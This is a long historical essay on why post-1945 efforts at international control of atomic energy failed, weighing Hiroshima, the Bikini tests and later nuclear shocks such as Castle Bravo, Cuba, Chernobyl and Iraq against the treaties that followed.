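Fred Vinson, the treasury secretary, led the opposition. He feared that the United States would give everything and receive nothing, and he recalled how the country had scrapped much of its navy and then slept until Japan attacked. The attorney general, Tom Clark, wanted to keep carrying a big stick, and the agriculture secretary, Clinton Anderson, wanted to keep the secret. Truman intervened to say that they were considering an exchange of scientific knowledge only, not industrial methods. He believed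 relations with the Soviet Union were improving.

Six speakers agreed with Stimson outright and three opposed him. Another three supported him but wanted to delay a decision, one by six months so that everyone could cool down. Some of the six ran minor agencies, and Byrnes, the most important sceptic, was in London. Even so, the discussion fits poorly with Graham's claim that most of the cabinet opposed international control.

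The notes do not record anyone mentioning Hiroshima or Nagasaki. Vinson drew his lesson from American disarmament between the wars, and his allies did not want to lose an advantage they would have had as soon as the bomb worked, even without the bombings.

Two senior officials followed up in writing. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* supported Stimson and pointed out that Stimson had not proposed telling anyone how to make the weapon. Acheson, in a memorandum among Truman's papers, argued that secrecy was futile and dangerous, and that the alternative to cooperation was a race towards mutual destruction. The press had already reported a cruder version of the proposal. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Bomb Secret*, relaying a story from *The New York Times*, said that Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, wanted to reveal the secret to Russia.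 Officials in Moscow followed the argument too. TASS's *Reactions to Truman's Message to Congress about the Atomic Bomb* (1945), a secret digest from the Soviet news agency in October, described the dispute between Americans who wanted to keep the secret and those who wanted international control.

### Byrnes changes course

Byrnes tried the approach that Stimson had warned against. Stimson wrote in his diary in early September that Byrnes wanted to have the bomb in his pocket when he met Molotov and the other foreign ministers in London. Time's *International* reported that Byrnes publicly condemned loose talk of giving the secret away just before he left. The ministers had come to settle the peace in Europe. Time's correspondent found them wrangling for two weeks, first over procedure and then over more important matters, and the conference broke up without agreement. If Byrnes expected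 the bomb to make Molotov more flexible, he was disappointed.

Zaidi and Dafoe attribute Byrnes's later change of mind to this disappointment, but it took time to have an effect. In the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945), dated 10 October, Byrnes said that he felt closest to General Groves's views. He wanted to work out "a decent peace" before any international talks on the bomb, and intended to plead with Truman not to push the idea of consulting other countries. James Forrestal, the navy secretary, asked whether they were going to turn the bomb over to "a piece of paper".

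Oppenheimer then went to see Byrnes and told him that the United States should have approached Stalin a month earlier. Byrnes replied that Oppenheimer was a fine scientist but did not know the facts of international affairs or have responsibility for them. Byrnes's more serious objection, according to the State Department's minutes of 23 October, was about inspection. American representatives could barely travel or get information in Soviet-occupied Romania and Bulgaria, and he expected conditions in the Soviet Union to be considerably worse. He did not see how anyone could carry out free inspection there. Oppenheimer eventually admitted that the situation was pretty bad.

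This objection supports the rival explanation that control failed because the two sides mistrusted each other over Europe. Byrnes would have known that the Soviet Union was a closed country even without Hiroshima. His example of Bulgaria was also better than he probably knew, because Stalin had ordered Beria's committee to look for uranium there, among other places.

By then Truman had promised Congress that he would hold international talks, and Attlee was coming to Washington to discuss the bomb. In November Byrnes publicly denied that the United States was using it as a diplomatic or military threat. He then arranged the Moscow conference, although Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, doubted that it could succeed without more preparation. The Australian official Duncan recorded in *Duncan to Chifley, Makin and Evatt* that Byrnes put a United Nations commission on atomic energy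 first on his tentative agenda, but the Department of Energy notes that the Soviets moved atomic energy to the end.

The bomb at first encouraged Byrnes to bargain harder, but the Soviets showed no sign of giving way, and within three months he was offering them talks. Stalin's toughness may have helped produce the offer, though this is hard to prove because Byrnes was also under pressure from Truman's public promises and from the British.

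### Generals, spies and Congress

The American military had strong doubts about giving up the bomb. In January 1946, planners working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that no realistic system of inspection was yet in sight, and that even a 99 per cent effective one would be no guarantee. In the State Department's *Memorandum by the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the State–War–Navy Coordinating Committee* (1946), they wrote that the United States should not destroy its bombs and, until there had been definite progress on safeguards, should share nothing beyond basic theory. They also objected to foreign inspectors in American factories because the inspectors would learn commercial secrets, and they expected other countries to object just as strongly.

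The planners believed that a great power starting from scratch would need fifteen to twenty years to make a bomb without outside help, or five to seven with it. Many people in the West shared their low opinion of Soviet industry. In 1948 Groves compared the Soviet economy to an oxcart and the American economy to an automobile. An official who held these views had little reason to make concessions in 1946.

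But the planners also had a strong reason to want international control. The United States had large cities and centralised industries, which made it an unusually good target, and a few bombs could kill millions of its people. They urged the government to take the lead on control before other countries caught up. For the same reason, they wanted the country to maintain overseas bases and keep its armed forces ready until effective international safeguards existed.

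In February 1946 the public learned about a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected with secret documents the previous September, and the Canadian police now began arresting suspects. Some had passed on information about the atomic project.

Historians disagree about how much the Gouzenko spy scandal affected American policy. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Katherine Sibley thinks it undermined trust in the Soviet Union, while Herken doubts that it made much difference. Mackenzie King told Truman about Gouzenko at the end of September, well before they signed the declaration on international control with Attlee, so the spying alone had not deterred Truman. The publicity did more damage, partly because Congress was then writing a law on atomic energy.

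Senator Brien McMahon had introduced the bill in December 1945, when it encouraged the sharing of scientific information. After the scandal, senators rewrote that part to restrict sharing. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, seven weeks after Baruch's speech. The act gave control of atomic energy to a civilian commission but also created a broad legal category of "restricted data", which covered the manufacture of bombs, the production of their explosive material and the use of that material for power. Anyone who passed on such data intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

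The Act also banned exchanges of information on industrial uses with all other countries, including Britain, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards were in place. A later treaty could override the Act, so international control was still possible. But the Act wrote into law one of the American negotiating positions, that safeguards had to come before information. This would have made it much harder for Baruch to offer the Soviets early disclosure in return for early inspection, if he had wanted to.

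The fight over the law hurt international control in another way. Zaidi and Dafoe think that Republicans and conservatives who wanted the military to have a large role in atomic energy at home also sided with the military against international control. They suspect the division would have been less sharp if the two debates had not coincided, or if the domestic debate had come after the international one.

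Hiroshima had little to do with the spy ring, which the Soviets had set up during the war to get at a secret they already knew existed. But the bombings made atomic secrets a public obsession, which probably made the scandal worse.

### Would control have failed anyway?

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that "failure was overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They do not think better information or clearer policymaking would have saved the negotiations. In their view, agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945, fewer conflicts in Europe and Asia, or two countries with roughly equal military power.

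Inspection was the hardest problem. Any system strict enough to reassure the United States would have shown foreigners where the Soviet Union kept its mines, laboratories and factories. That information would have been useful to anyone planning to bomb them, and several American generals favoured using force to stop the Soviets from getting the bomb. Stalin was also hostile to foreign missions on Soviet soil. The inspection problem came from the American monopoly on the bomb and the closed Soviet system, and it would have existed even if the United States had never used the weapon.

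Washington had its own reasons to keep the bomb. The United States was reducing its army after the war and could not have defended Europe against a Soviet invasion with conventional forces. Officials saw the bomb as a substitute, and many also thought it gave the country diplomatic power. Groves thought the United States could give up the bomb only when war had been effectively outlawed, and he did not expect that to happen.

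Disputes with no direct connection to the bomb also worsened relations. The two governments had been disagreeing about Poland and other parts of Europe since early 1945, and Truman's cancellation of wartime aid to the Soviet Union may have hardened attitudes in Moscow. By 28 November, the British diplomat Balfour (1945) was reporting in *Memorandum by Mr. Balfour* that Americans had deep misgivings about Soviet conduct in Europe and the Middle East, which Soviet secrecy made much worse.

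Several shocks followed within a few weeks in early 1946. *George Kennan's 'Long Telegram'* (Kennan, 1946), sent from Moscow to Washington on 22 February, traced Soviet hostility to Russian insecurity and communist ideology. The Soviets then missed a deadline to withdraw their troops from Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. These events came around the time of the spy scandal and before Baruch had presented any plan, so it is very hard to measure how any one event affected American trust.

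The case against the hardening claim is therefore strong but incomplete. If international control would have failed anyway, the bombings were not needed to make it fail, but they could still have made both governments more suspicious. The causes of the failure were also connected, as Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge. American officials would have been slower to rely on the bomb to defend Europe if they had not just seen it used in a war, and Stalin was harder to deal with partly because he thought the Americans were trying to intimidate him. Without the bombings, several of these causes might have been weaker at once. The inspection problem would have remained, and it was probably enough by itself to prevent an agreement.

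The secrecy Bohr had warned about also damaged trust. The History Reader's *How Much Did Stalin Know?* points out that even if the spies had told Stalin nothing, he would have realised after Hiroshima that his allies had deliberately kept him in the dark. If Holloway is right that Stalin saw the attack as aimed at him, it gave him a further reason for distrust, but nobody can say how much it added.

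The bomb's effect on bargaining is clearest outside the atomic talks. On 16 August 1945 Stalin asked Truman to let Soviet troops occupy part of Hokkaido, the northernmost of Japan's main islands. A few months earlier the US War Department had considered letting the Soviets occupy the whole island and even part of Honshu. Truman refused Stalin's request, and an article from the Wilson Center argues that Hiroshima had changed his view. The United States no longer needed Soviet help to defeat Japan, so it had less reason to make concessions in return.

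The American monopoly had a similar effect in the talks on international control. Wallace complained in 1946 that the Baruch Plan asked the Soviets to give up their only two bargaining advantages immediately, American ignorance of their uranium deposits and of their scientific progress. The United States had much stronger advantages: a stockpile of bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases around the world.

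## Would a demonstration without deaths have done better?

Franck's committee hoped that a demonstration, an explosion that showed the bomb's power without killing anyone, would frighten governments without destroying their trust in the United States. Nobody tried this in 1945. But in July 1946, shortly after presenting the Baruch Plan, the United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific while foreign observers watched, including three from the Soviet Union. The reactions of these observers and the American public are the closest thing to a test of the committee's idea.

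### The choices in June 1945

In the early summer of 1945, officials and scientists discussed several alternatives to revealing the bomb in a surprise attack. When the Interim Committee met on 31 May, General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, suggested inviting two prominent Soviet scientists to watch the Trinity test, according to the Nuclear Museum. Franck's group wanted to explode the bomb in a desert or on a barren island with the wartime allies watching. Other proposals were to warn Japan before bombing it and to tell Stalin about the weapon in advance.

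Unlike the rest, a warning to Japan would have aimed mainly at surrender. In a later note held by the Truman Library, Truman wrote that in June he had suggested giving Japan a chance to surrender after the test, and that Japan had refused it. On 26 July the Allies did call on Japan to surrender, but they threatened only "prompt and utter destruction" and did not mention an atomic bomb.

James Franck took his committee's report to Washington on 12 June. One of Stimson's aides falsely told him that the secretary was out of town, and it is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The idea of a demonstration did reach the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel, whose members were Arthur Compton, Robert Oppenheimer and the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Enrico Fermi.

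The panel replied on 16 June in a two-page paper, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). The panel wanted the first use of the bomb to improve international relations and save American lives. It summarised the case for a demonstration fairly, including the fear that an attack would weaken America's position in later negotiations. But it could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war", and so saw no acceptable alternative to military use.

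The panel was asking whether a demonstration could replace an attack, whereas Franck's committee had asked whether it would help governments agree on control. An explosion on an island might have failed to sway the Japanese army but still made it easier to negotiate with Moscow. The panel leaned towards thinking that military use would help international relations too, but it offered little argument for this, saying only that people who held this view cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon. The four physicists also said they had no special competence in political problems.

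The two aims were partly compatible, since Franck's committee had left open the option of bombing Japan after a demonstration. The demonstration would have used up one of very few bombs and perhaps prolonged the fighting by some weeks. Bombing Japan afterward would also have undone much of the demonstration's benefit, because the United States could no longer have said that it had such a weapon and did not use it.

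On 21 June the Interim Committee sided with the panel. According to Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics*, the committee wanted the bomb used as soon as possible and without warning. The panel had also recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before it was used. The committee advised Truman to tell Stalin at the Potsdam conference that the United States was working on the bomb and expected to use it against Japan. It suggested he might add that later talks could make the bomb "an aid to peace", a phrase the Department of Energy quotes.

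### What Truman told Stalin

On 4 July, Stimson explained to the Combined Policy Committee (1945), which managed the atomic partnership with Britain and Canada, roughly what Truman might tell Stalin about the bomb at Potsdam. He feared that if Truman said nothing there and then used the bomb within weeks, the three great allies would find it harder to be frank with each other. He had therefore advised Truman to watch the mood of the conference. If the Soviets were open about other matters, Truman could say that the Americans were developing an atomic weapon and would soon try to use it, and that if it worked, the allies would need to discuss how to handle it in the interests of peace. If Stalin pressed for details, Truman could say that he was not ready to go further.

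American officials had timed the Potsdam conference to coincide with the Trinity test. According to the Department of Energy's history, news of the test's success raised Truman's confidence and hardened his resolve towards the Soviet Union. Churchill called the bomb "a miracle of deliverance".

On 24 July, after a formal session, Truman walked over to Stalin without his own interpreter and told him that the United States had a new weapon of unusually destructive force. Stalin said he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would use it well against Japan. Truman did not say that the weapon was atomic or mention the discussions about peace that Stimson and the Interim Committee had suggested.

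The American position hardened at Potsdam after the Trinity test, which killed nobody, so the destruction of Hiroshima cannot explain the change. Truman and his advisers became more confident because they knew the weapon worked, and they would have known that just as well after an explosion on a barren island. This is a serious problem for the idea that a demonstration would have kept both governments open to agreement.

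Resentment of Soviet secrecy may have mattered too, though this suggestion comes from press speculation. That September the N.Z. Press Association reported a belief that Truman had felt entitled to keep quiet because Stalin had refused to share the secrets of Soviet rocket guns and tanks during the war.

### Telling Stalin what he already knew

Truman could have told Stalin much more at Potsdam without revealing anything new, because Soviet agents had already described the plutonium bomb in detail, as Merkulov's letter of 10 July shows. Telling Stalin would have been valuable mainly as a sign of good faith. Truman did not know about the spies, so he would have believed he was giving something up. Stalin could have checked Truman's account against his agents' reports and seen that it was true. Bohr had hoped that governments would judge each other's sincerity in much this way.

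Stimson's version would have been a weak sign, however. After years of American and British secrecy, Truman would have told Stalin about an attack only weeks away and then declined to answer questions. Stalin might well have taken this as notice that the balance of power had changed. If, as Holloway argues, he believed the attack on Japan was meant to intimidate him, a polite announcement beforehand might have confirmed his suspicion. A firm offer of talks before the attack would have been harder to read that way, but Truman's advisers had not agreed on one.

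If two Soviet physicists had watched Trinity, as Marshall suggested, they would have seen that Merkulov had greatly underestimated the force of the bomb. Their report would have given Stalin more reason to negotiate, but also to speed up his own project.

### Two explosions at Bikini

The Bikini tests, named Operation Crossroads, grew out of a quarrel between the American armed services. Army Air Force leaders thought bombers had made navies obsolete and proposed sinking captured Japanese ships with atomic bombs. The Navy took up the idea because it wanted to learn how ships could survive. It assembled more than 90 target ships in the lagoon and moved 167 islanders off the atoll. The islanders expected to return soon, but later tests made their home almost uninhabitable.

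Truman postponed the first explosion from 15 May to 1 July because the earlier date would have interfered with the talks at the United Nations, according to the National Security Archive's *Operation Crossroads 70 Years Later* (2016). The delay did not help much, since the test then took place 17 days after Baruch's speech and 12 days after Gromyko's reply.

The American government invited each of the other eleven members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission to send two observers and a journalist. The State Department's invitation, *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic Representatives* (1946), stressed that the tests were an American undertaking, not an international one. Twenty-two official foreign observers sailed on the USS *Panamint*. Another ship carried most of the press, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Operation Crossroads* (2025) counts 168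 journalists in all.

Moscow sent observers to Bikini who could use what they saw. Semyon Alexandrov, a mining expert, managed the uranium ore supply for the Soviet bomb project. Mikhail Meshcheryakov, who ran a cyclotron laboratory, replaced the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn at the last minute, and several people on the ship took him for a secret policeman. Khokhlov, the press observer, represented the newspaper *Red Fleet* but was actually a naval officer who headed a design department, according to Nuremberg Media's *Operation Crossroads Launched at Bikini Atoll* (2021).

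The first test, Able, was a weak demonstration. An aircraft dropped a bomb of the Nagasaki type and missed the aiming point by at least 1,500 feet. Five ships sank and about 40 others were damaged. One of General Groves's aides, watching from 20 miles away, could barely feel the heat or hear the blast, and reported that the journalists were "violent in criticism". Alexandrov pointed to the cloud, shrugged and said, "Not so much," according to Time's *Test for Mankind*.

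Most of the animals on the target ships initially survived, which made the bomb seem even weaker. But radiation kills slowly, and 35 per cent of them were dead by the end of September, according to *Learning the Wrong Lessons from Hiroshima* (Jacobs 2022). A board advising the Joint Chiefs of Staff secretly concluded that the explosion would have killed the crew of every ship within a mile.

The underwater test on 25 July, Baker, was much more alarming. It threw up a column of water more than a mile high, which fell back and covered the fleet in radioactive spray. Nine ships sank. The board told Washington that the ships still afloat had become "radioactive stoves" that would have burned every living thing on board. The Navy tried to scrub them clean for about two weeks and then gave up, having exposed many of its men to radiation. Jacobs writes that the military hid this disaster from the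 public until 1948, when David Bradley, a doctor who had monitored radiation at Bikini, published *No Place to Hide*.

People outside the government therefore saw a disappointing explosion and then a spectacular one, but did not learn the most frightening result. The officials who did learn it wanted more bombs, and the board urged the United States to keep producing atomic material for as long as anyone could use atomic weapons against the country.

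### "But we don't believe you"

Soviet commentators both belittled the Bikini tests and protested against them. On 4 July, a Moscow radio commentator, I. Lemin, called them "a stimulus to an armaments race", according to The Evening Star's *Undersea atomic test scheduled by Blandy for July 25 at Bikini* (1946). He summed up their political meaning as "atomic diplomacy", but also pointed out that fewer ships had sunk than American naval circles had expected. The State Department's editors noted that Soviet newspapers generally treated the bombs' power as a disappointment.

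An unsigned American memorandum on the observers, released by the National Security Archive, describes how the two Soviet observers behaved on the ship. They nearly caused a riot over their cabin, which had no porthole because the Navy had assigned rooms alphabetically by country. They threatened to leave when the ship's newspaper printed a story about a new book by William Bullitt that they considered an insult. When asked what was wrong with the Baruch Plan, they said it left the United States too powerful. They replied "But we don't believe you" when reminded that the Americans had promised to destroy their bombs.

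Alexandrov spoke more freely to Paul Galtsoff, a Russian-born biologist working for the American government. Galtsoff wrote down one midnight conversation in his diary the day after Baker and read from it to an American official in August. According to the National Security Archive's *Interview with Dr Paul S Galtsoff* (1946), Alexandrov said the only purpose of the tests was to frighten the Soviets. He thought the first had been such a flop that it had forced the Americans to compromise over Trieste, a port that Italy and Yugoslavia both claimed. He said the Soviet Union would never accept the Baruch Plan, because the Americans would keep the factories, the materials and the experience of making bombs while everyone else went without.

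This is a second-hand account of an angry man, and Galtsoff suspected that Alexandrov had picked him because he was a government employee who would pass a bluff to Washington. But the complaint about the Baruch Plan matches what both Soviet observers had told others. It had little to do with whether the bomb had killed anyone, because the American government would still have had the factories and the experience if it had only exploded bombs on empty islands.

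If Alexandrov really was frightened, as he said, he saw the explosion as a threat even though the Americans had invited him to watch it. Franck's committee had hoped that openness would prevent this reaction. It did not at Bikini, although the bombing of Japan may have contributed to Alexandrov's suspicions. He grew more suspicious as he toured American bases in the Pacific, and when the ship reached the fortifications at Truk, he asked whether this was humanity or imperialism.

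The Soviet government also learned things of practical use. Meshcheryakov's 110-page report went to Beria, who summarised it for Stalin, according to published Russian documents described in *Operation Crossroads at 70* (Wellerstein, 2016). The published collection leaves out the full report, which may have taken the bomb more seriously than the Soviet press did. Officials later cited Meshcheryakov's time at Bikini as a qualification when he helped plan the first Soviet test in 1949.

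The tests did not start the Soviet arms programme or visibly change its direction. The Council of Ministers had approved work on two bomb designs ten days before the first test, Able. When Molotov proposed a softer line on inspection that autumn, he cited American attacks on the Soviet position.

When Alexandrov landed in San Francisco, he told reporters that his country was preparing its own test and would probably invite UN members "in the same proportion", according to Time. He denied it the next day, but Galtsoff, who had translated the statement, insisted that his translation was correct.

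### Relief in America

Some Americans had expected much worse from the tests. *Breath-Holding Before a Blast* (1946), a magazine article published on the day of the Able test, described people who thought the bomb would destroy gravity or blow a hole in the seabed and let the oceans drain away. In *Operation Crossroads* (1946), published in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, a participant recalled that Bikini was "a pretty dead story" after the first explosion. He found this odd because nearly all the dire predictions had been about the second.

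William Laurence, the science editor of *The New York Times*, who had also seen the explosions at Trinity and Nagasaki, came back from Bikini alarmed at how complacent the public had become. *Behind the "Experiment" at Bikini* (Davis, 1946) quotes him as writing that the tests' effect on public attitudes mattered far more than their technical results, and that by this standard they were "a tragedy of errors". Davis, writing in the socialist newspaper *Labor Action*, blamed the Navy and the press for encouraging this complacency. An Army engineer's account lends some support to that, saying that naval officers at Bikini made so much of the ships still afloat that the Manhattan Project's observers found it funny.

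Some of the foreign observers worried about the same thing. Frank Beswick, a Labour member of the British Parliament, thought the worst outcome would be the public growing cynical or blasé about the bomb. Air Vice-Marshal Stedman of Canada made the same argument as Conant, but about a test. He regretted the tendency to play down the bomb's effects because he thought fear of it was forcing nations to cooperate as they never would otherwise.

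A committee of the US Social Science Research Council had arranged the surveys in June, before Able, and in August, after Baker, to measure how the tests affected public opinion. The surveys included short polls as well as the long interviews. Crutchfield, Campbell and colleagues (1947) reported the full results in *Public reaction to the atomic bomb and world affairs*, and Cottrell and Eberhart (1948) followed with a book, *American opinion on world affairs in the atomic age*.

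In Eberhart's summary of the long interviews, many Americans were surprised that the bomb had not sunk more ships, but they still thought of it as a weapon in a class of its own. Only about 1 per cent said that people had exaggerated its danger. Laurence may therefore have been right that people felt relieved, but they were probably relieved that the wilder predictions had not come true, and this did not change their basic view of the weapon.

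These answers are weaker evidence on whether Bikini made people calmer, because Eberhart's finding that half the public was not worried covers the whole summer. Well over a third of the public also thought the United States would find a defence before other countries had the bomb, because they had great faith in American science.

Gallup's question about the atomic secret allows a rough comparison over a longer period. The share of respondents who wanted to keep the secret rose by seven percentage points between April and October 1946. The two public tests took place between those dates, but so did months of quarrelling with the Soviet Union, which could easily account for the rise. At the least, the tests did not produce a surge of support for sharing control.

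### How a demonstration in 1945 would have differed

The Bikini tests came after Hiroshima, so everyone who watched them knew what one bomb had done to a city, and the five ships sunk in the Able test were an anticlimax. An audience in July 1945 would have had no such comparison, and a single bomb with the force of thousands of tons of TNT might have astonished them. But they would also have had less reason to believe that it could destroy a city. Americans kept their high opinion of the bomb after Able partly because they had already seen the photographs from Japan.

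The political message was different too. Franck's committee wanted the United States to show the weapon and offer to give it up at the same time. At Bikini, the United States was learning more about atomic warfare while asking other countries to renounce it. Conant told a meeting at the Council on Foreign Relations that the Soviets were more likely to agree to control if the United States kept making bombs. But Alexandrov's remarks on the ship suggest that the tests made the American promise to disarm harder to believe. A first demonstration, before the United States had much of a stockpile, would have been easier to present as restraint.

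The organisers had also chosen a target that hid the bomb's main effect. Oppenheimer complained to Truman before the tests that damage to ships was a trivial question, since the weapon's "overwhelming effectiveness" lay in bombing cities. The Federation of American Scientists, a new association of the project's scientists, warned that one bomb might sink just a ship or two because it completely destroyed only about one square mile. A demonstration in a desert or on a barren island would have had a similar weakness unless the organisers had put up buildings there.

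Staging also affected a test's impact. The Trinity test took place before dawn, and its light made Conant think the sky had caught fire. Able took place in bright sunshine, with most of the witnesses about 20 miles away. The film of Baker was more effective. The Americans showed it that summer in Paris, where governments were negotiating the peace treaties, and a French newspaper reported that the audience left overwhelmed. But according to Time, the leading delegates were too busy to come, and the roughly 150 viewers were minor officials and military attachés.

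If the United States had invited Soviet scientists to a well-staged explosion in the summer of 1945 and had never used the bomb on a city, Stalin would have had one less reason to think that the Americans meant to intimidate him, and Truman could have pointed to a real act of restraint. Those are the strongest reasons to think that negotiations would have gone better. But the American monopoly would still have made the United States more confident, as it did at Potsdam. Stalin would still have wanted a bomb, and international control would still have required him to let foreign inspectors into a closed country. Most likely, the negotiations would have been somewhat less hostile but would have failed for the same main reasons.

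Even that modest conclusion is a problem for Compton and Conant, who defended the use of the bomb partly because they thought it would do more for peace than a harmless explosion could. The bombings gave people a picture of atomic war that Bikini could not match, but it did not produce an agreement. If a demonstration would have failed too, the diplomatic case for destroying two cities is very weak, and the justification has to rest on whatever the bombings did to end the war with Japan.

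## Which later nuclear shocks were followed by agreements?

Hiroshima alone cannot show whether a catastrophe helps governments agree, because the Second World War ended and the United Nations was founded in the same few months. Later nuclear shocks offer a rough comparison. Since 1945 governments have faced a disastrous weapons test, the Cuban missile crisis, several reactor accidents and a series of new nuclear powers. They reached agreements after only some of these.

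### Focusing events and policy windows

Political scientists have studied this question mostly within single countries. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, which he calls focusing events. He defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals that worse harm is possible, and that officials and the public learn of at almost the same time. Such an event pushes a problem up the agenda and gives people who already wanted a change a vivid example to use, but interest tends to fade if nobody has organised around the problem. Hiroshima fits the definition awkwardly, since the harm fell on an enemy and most Americans approved of the bombing.

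John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) argues that problems, proposals and political moods develop separately, and that major change becomes likely only when the three come together in a "policy window". According to Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a window may close because the crisis passes, a key person leaves or no single alternative emerges. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that most windows close unused. Drafting a workable proposal often takes longer than attention lasts, so a window favours people who already have a proposal, such as the "policy entrepreneur" that Cairney (2017) describes.

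Birkland (2018) thinks Kingdon's original idea of a focusing event was too broad, since it covered powerful symbols and officials' personal experiences as well as disasters. Kingdon was also describing the American federal government, where a majority can pass a law over the objections of the people it will bind, whereas a treaty needs the consent of the states it will bind. An agreement on atomic energy therefore needed a policy window to be open in Washington and Moscow at the same time, and a proposal that suited both.

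### Fallout, Cuba and the test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in a test called Castle Bravo. Its designers had expected about six megatons, but it yielded fifteen, roughly a thousand times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* describes how the Americans had to evacuate more than 230 people from three atolls and how Rongelap became uninhabitable. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* reports that islanders there mistook the powdery fallout for snow and some ate it. An estimated 665 Marshall Islanders received too much radiation. The fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, about 80 miles away, and one of its 23 crew later died.

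Bravo meets Birkland's definition much better than Hiroshima does. It was an accident, it hurt people who were not enemies of the United States, and the danger spread far beyond the Pacific. Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, called for a halt to testing within five weeks. But the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did not stop testing until late 1958, when they began a moratorium that lasted nearly three years. Advocates of new weapons pressed both Eisenhower and Kennedy to end it, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003).

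The talks on a permanent test ban stalled over verification, which had also stopped the UN Atomic Energy Commission. According to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, the United States wanted inspection, while the Soviet Union wanted to sign a treaty first and work out verification afterwards. The talks collapsed in 1960 after the Soviets shot down an American spy plane, and resumed under Kennedy but made little progress. Meanwhile, Americans began to worry about fallout. In 1959, radioactive material was found in wheat and milk in the northern United States, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

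In October 1962 American reconnaissance flights found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and Kennedy and Khrushchev were close to war for two weeks. One of Khrushchev's letters took Washington about twelve hours to receive and decode. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the "hotline". In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

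The test ban shows the value of having a treaty already drafted. In August 1962, seven weeks before the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans and the British presented two drafts in Geneva. One would have banned all tests and sent inspectors to check suspicious tremors. The other would have allowed underground tests and needed no inspectors, because other countries could detect explosions in the air from outside the testing country. The Soviets rejected both. After the crisis the two sides tried again to agree on a full ban, but Khrushchev would allow only two or three inspections a year and Kennedy wanted at least seven. In July 1963 they turned to the partial ban and finished the treaty in eleven days.

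It is harder to say which shock led to the 1963 test ban treaty. The Nuclear Museum quotes two arms control scholars, Robert Williams and Paul Viotti, who call the treaty a direct response to concern about the environmental damage from testing. History.com's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty signed* puts more emphasis on the Cuban missile crisis. The dates suggest that protests over fallout put a test ban on the agenda and led to the drafts, and that the crisis then gave the two leaders a reason to sign one. Neither country gave up much, since both carried out more tests after 1963, all underground, than before it.

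### India, Chernobyl and Iraq

India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974, hurting nobody, and called the test peaceful. The plutonium had come from a reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian research and that used heavy water from the United States. The exporters realised that they might be arming other countries too. Seven of them, including both superpowers, began meeting in London the following year and had agreed on common export guidelines by January 1976. They could build on a list of sensitive equipment that another committee had been compiling since 1971. The group later became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

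The agreement that followed India's 1974 nuclear test was among countries that sold nuclear technology. India and the other buyers took no part in the negotiations, so the sellers didn't have to persuade them. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed fairly easily because neither wanted more nuclear powers, and they would lose some sales under the rules but wouldn't have to give up any weapons.

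The quickest response came after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. About thirty workers and firefighters died within a few months, and radioactive material drifted over much of Europe. Staff at a Swedish power station detected it two days later, before the Soviet government had announced anything. By 26 September the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had adopted two conventions. One requires a country to promptly tell others about an accident whose radiation might reach them, and the other arranges emergency help. The agency had published non-binding guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, so the negotiators had existing texts to work from.

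The Soviet Union supported the two 1986 conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and providing assistance after them, although it had caused the Chernobyl accident and then kept quiet about it. Neither convention required it to close or rebuild any reactors. Countries did not adopt a convention on the safe operation of reactors until 1994, and even that one relied on governments reviewing each other's reports.

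Iraq alarmed governments because it had hidden a nuclear programme despite regular inspections. It had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 not to build nuclear weapons, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited to check the material it declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers found a large secret programme to enrich uranium, which Iraq had not declared.

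The nuclear suppliers, who already had a forum and a set of rules, responded first, extending their guidelines in April 1992 to equipment with both civilian and military uses. Reforming inspection took until May 1997, when the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol. The agency had no text ready in 1991, and the new rules would also apply to countries such as Germany and Japan, which had done nothing wrong and worried about their commercial secrets. The protocol is voluntary, but a country that accepts it must give inspectors more information and access to more places, and let them take samples to look for undeclared work.

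### Shocks without agreements, and agreements without shocks

The comparison has to include shocks that led to no treaty, because counting only those followed by treaties would make shocks look useful. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, severely shocked Washington, and negotiators already had the American and Soviet plans of 1946 to work from, but both countries built more weapons instead. Andrei Vyshinsky had welcomed the creation of the UN Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, but he responded to new Western proposals in November 1951 by saying he had laughed all night, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*.

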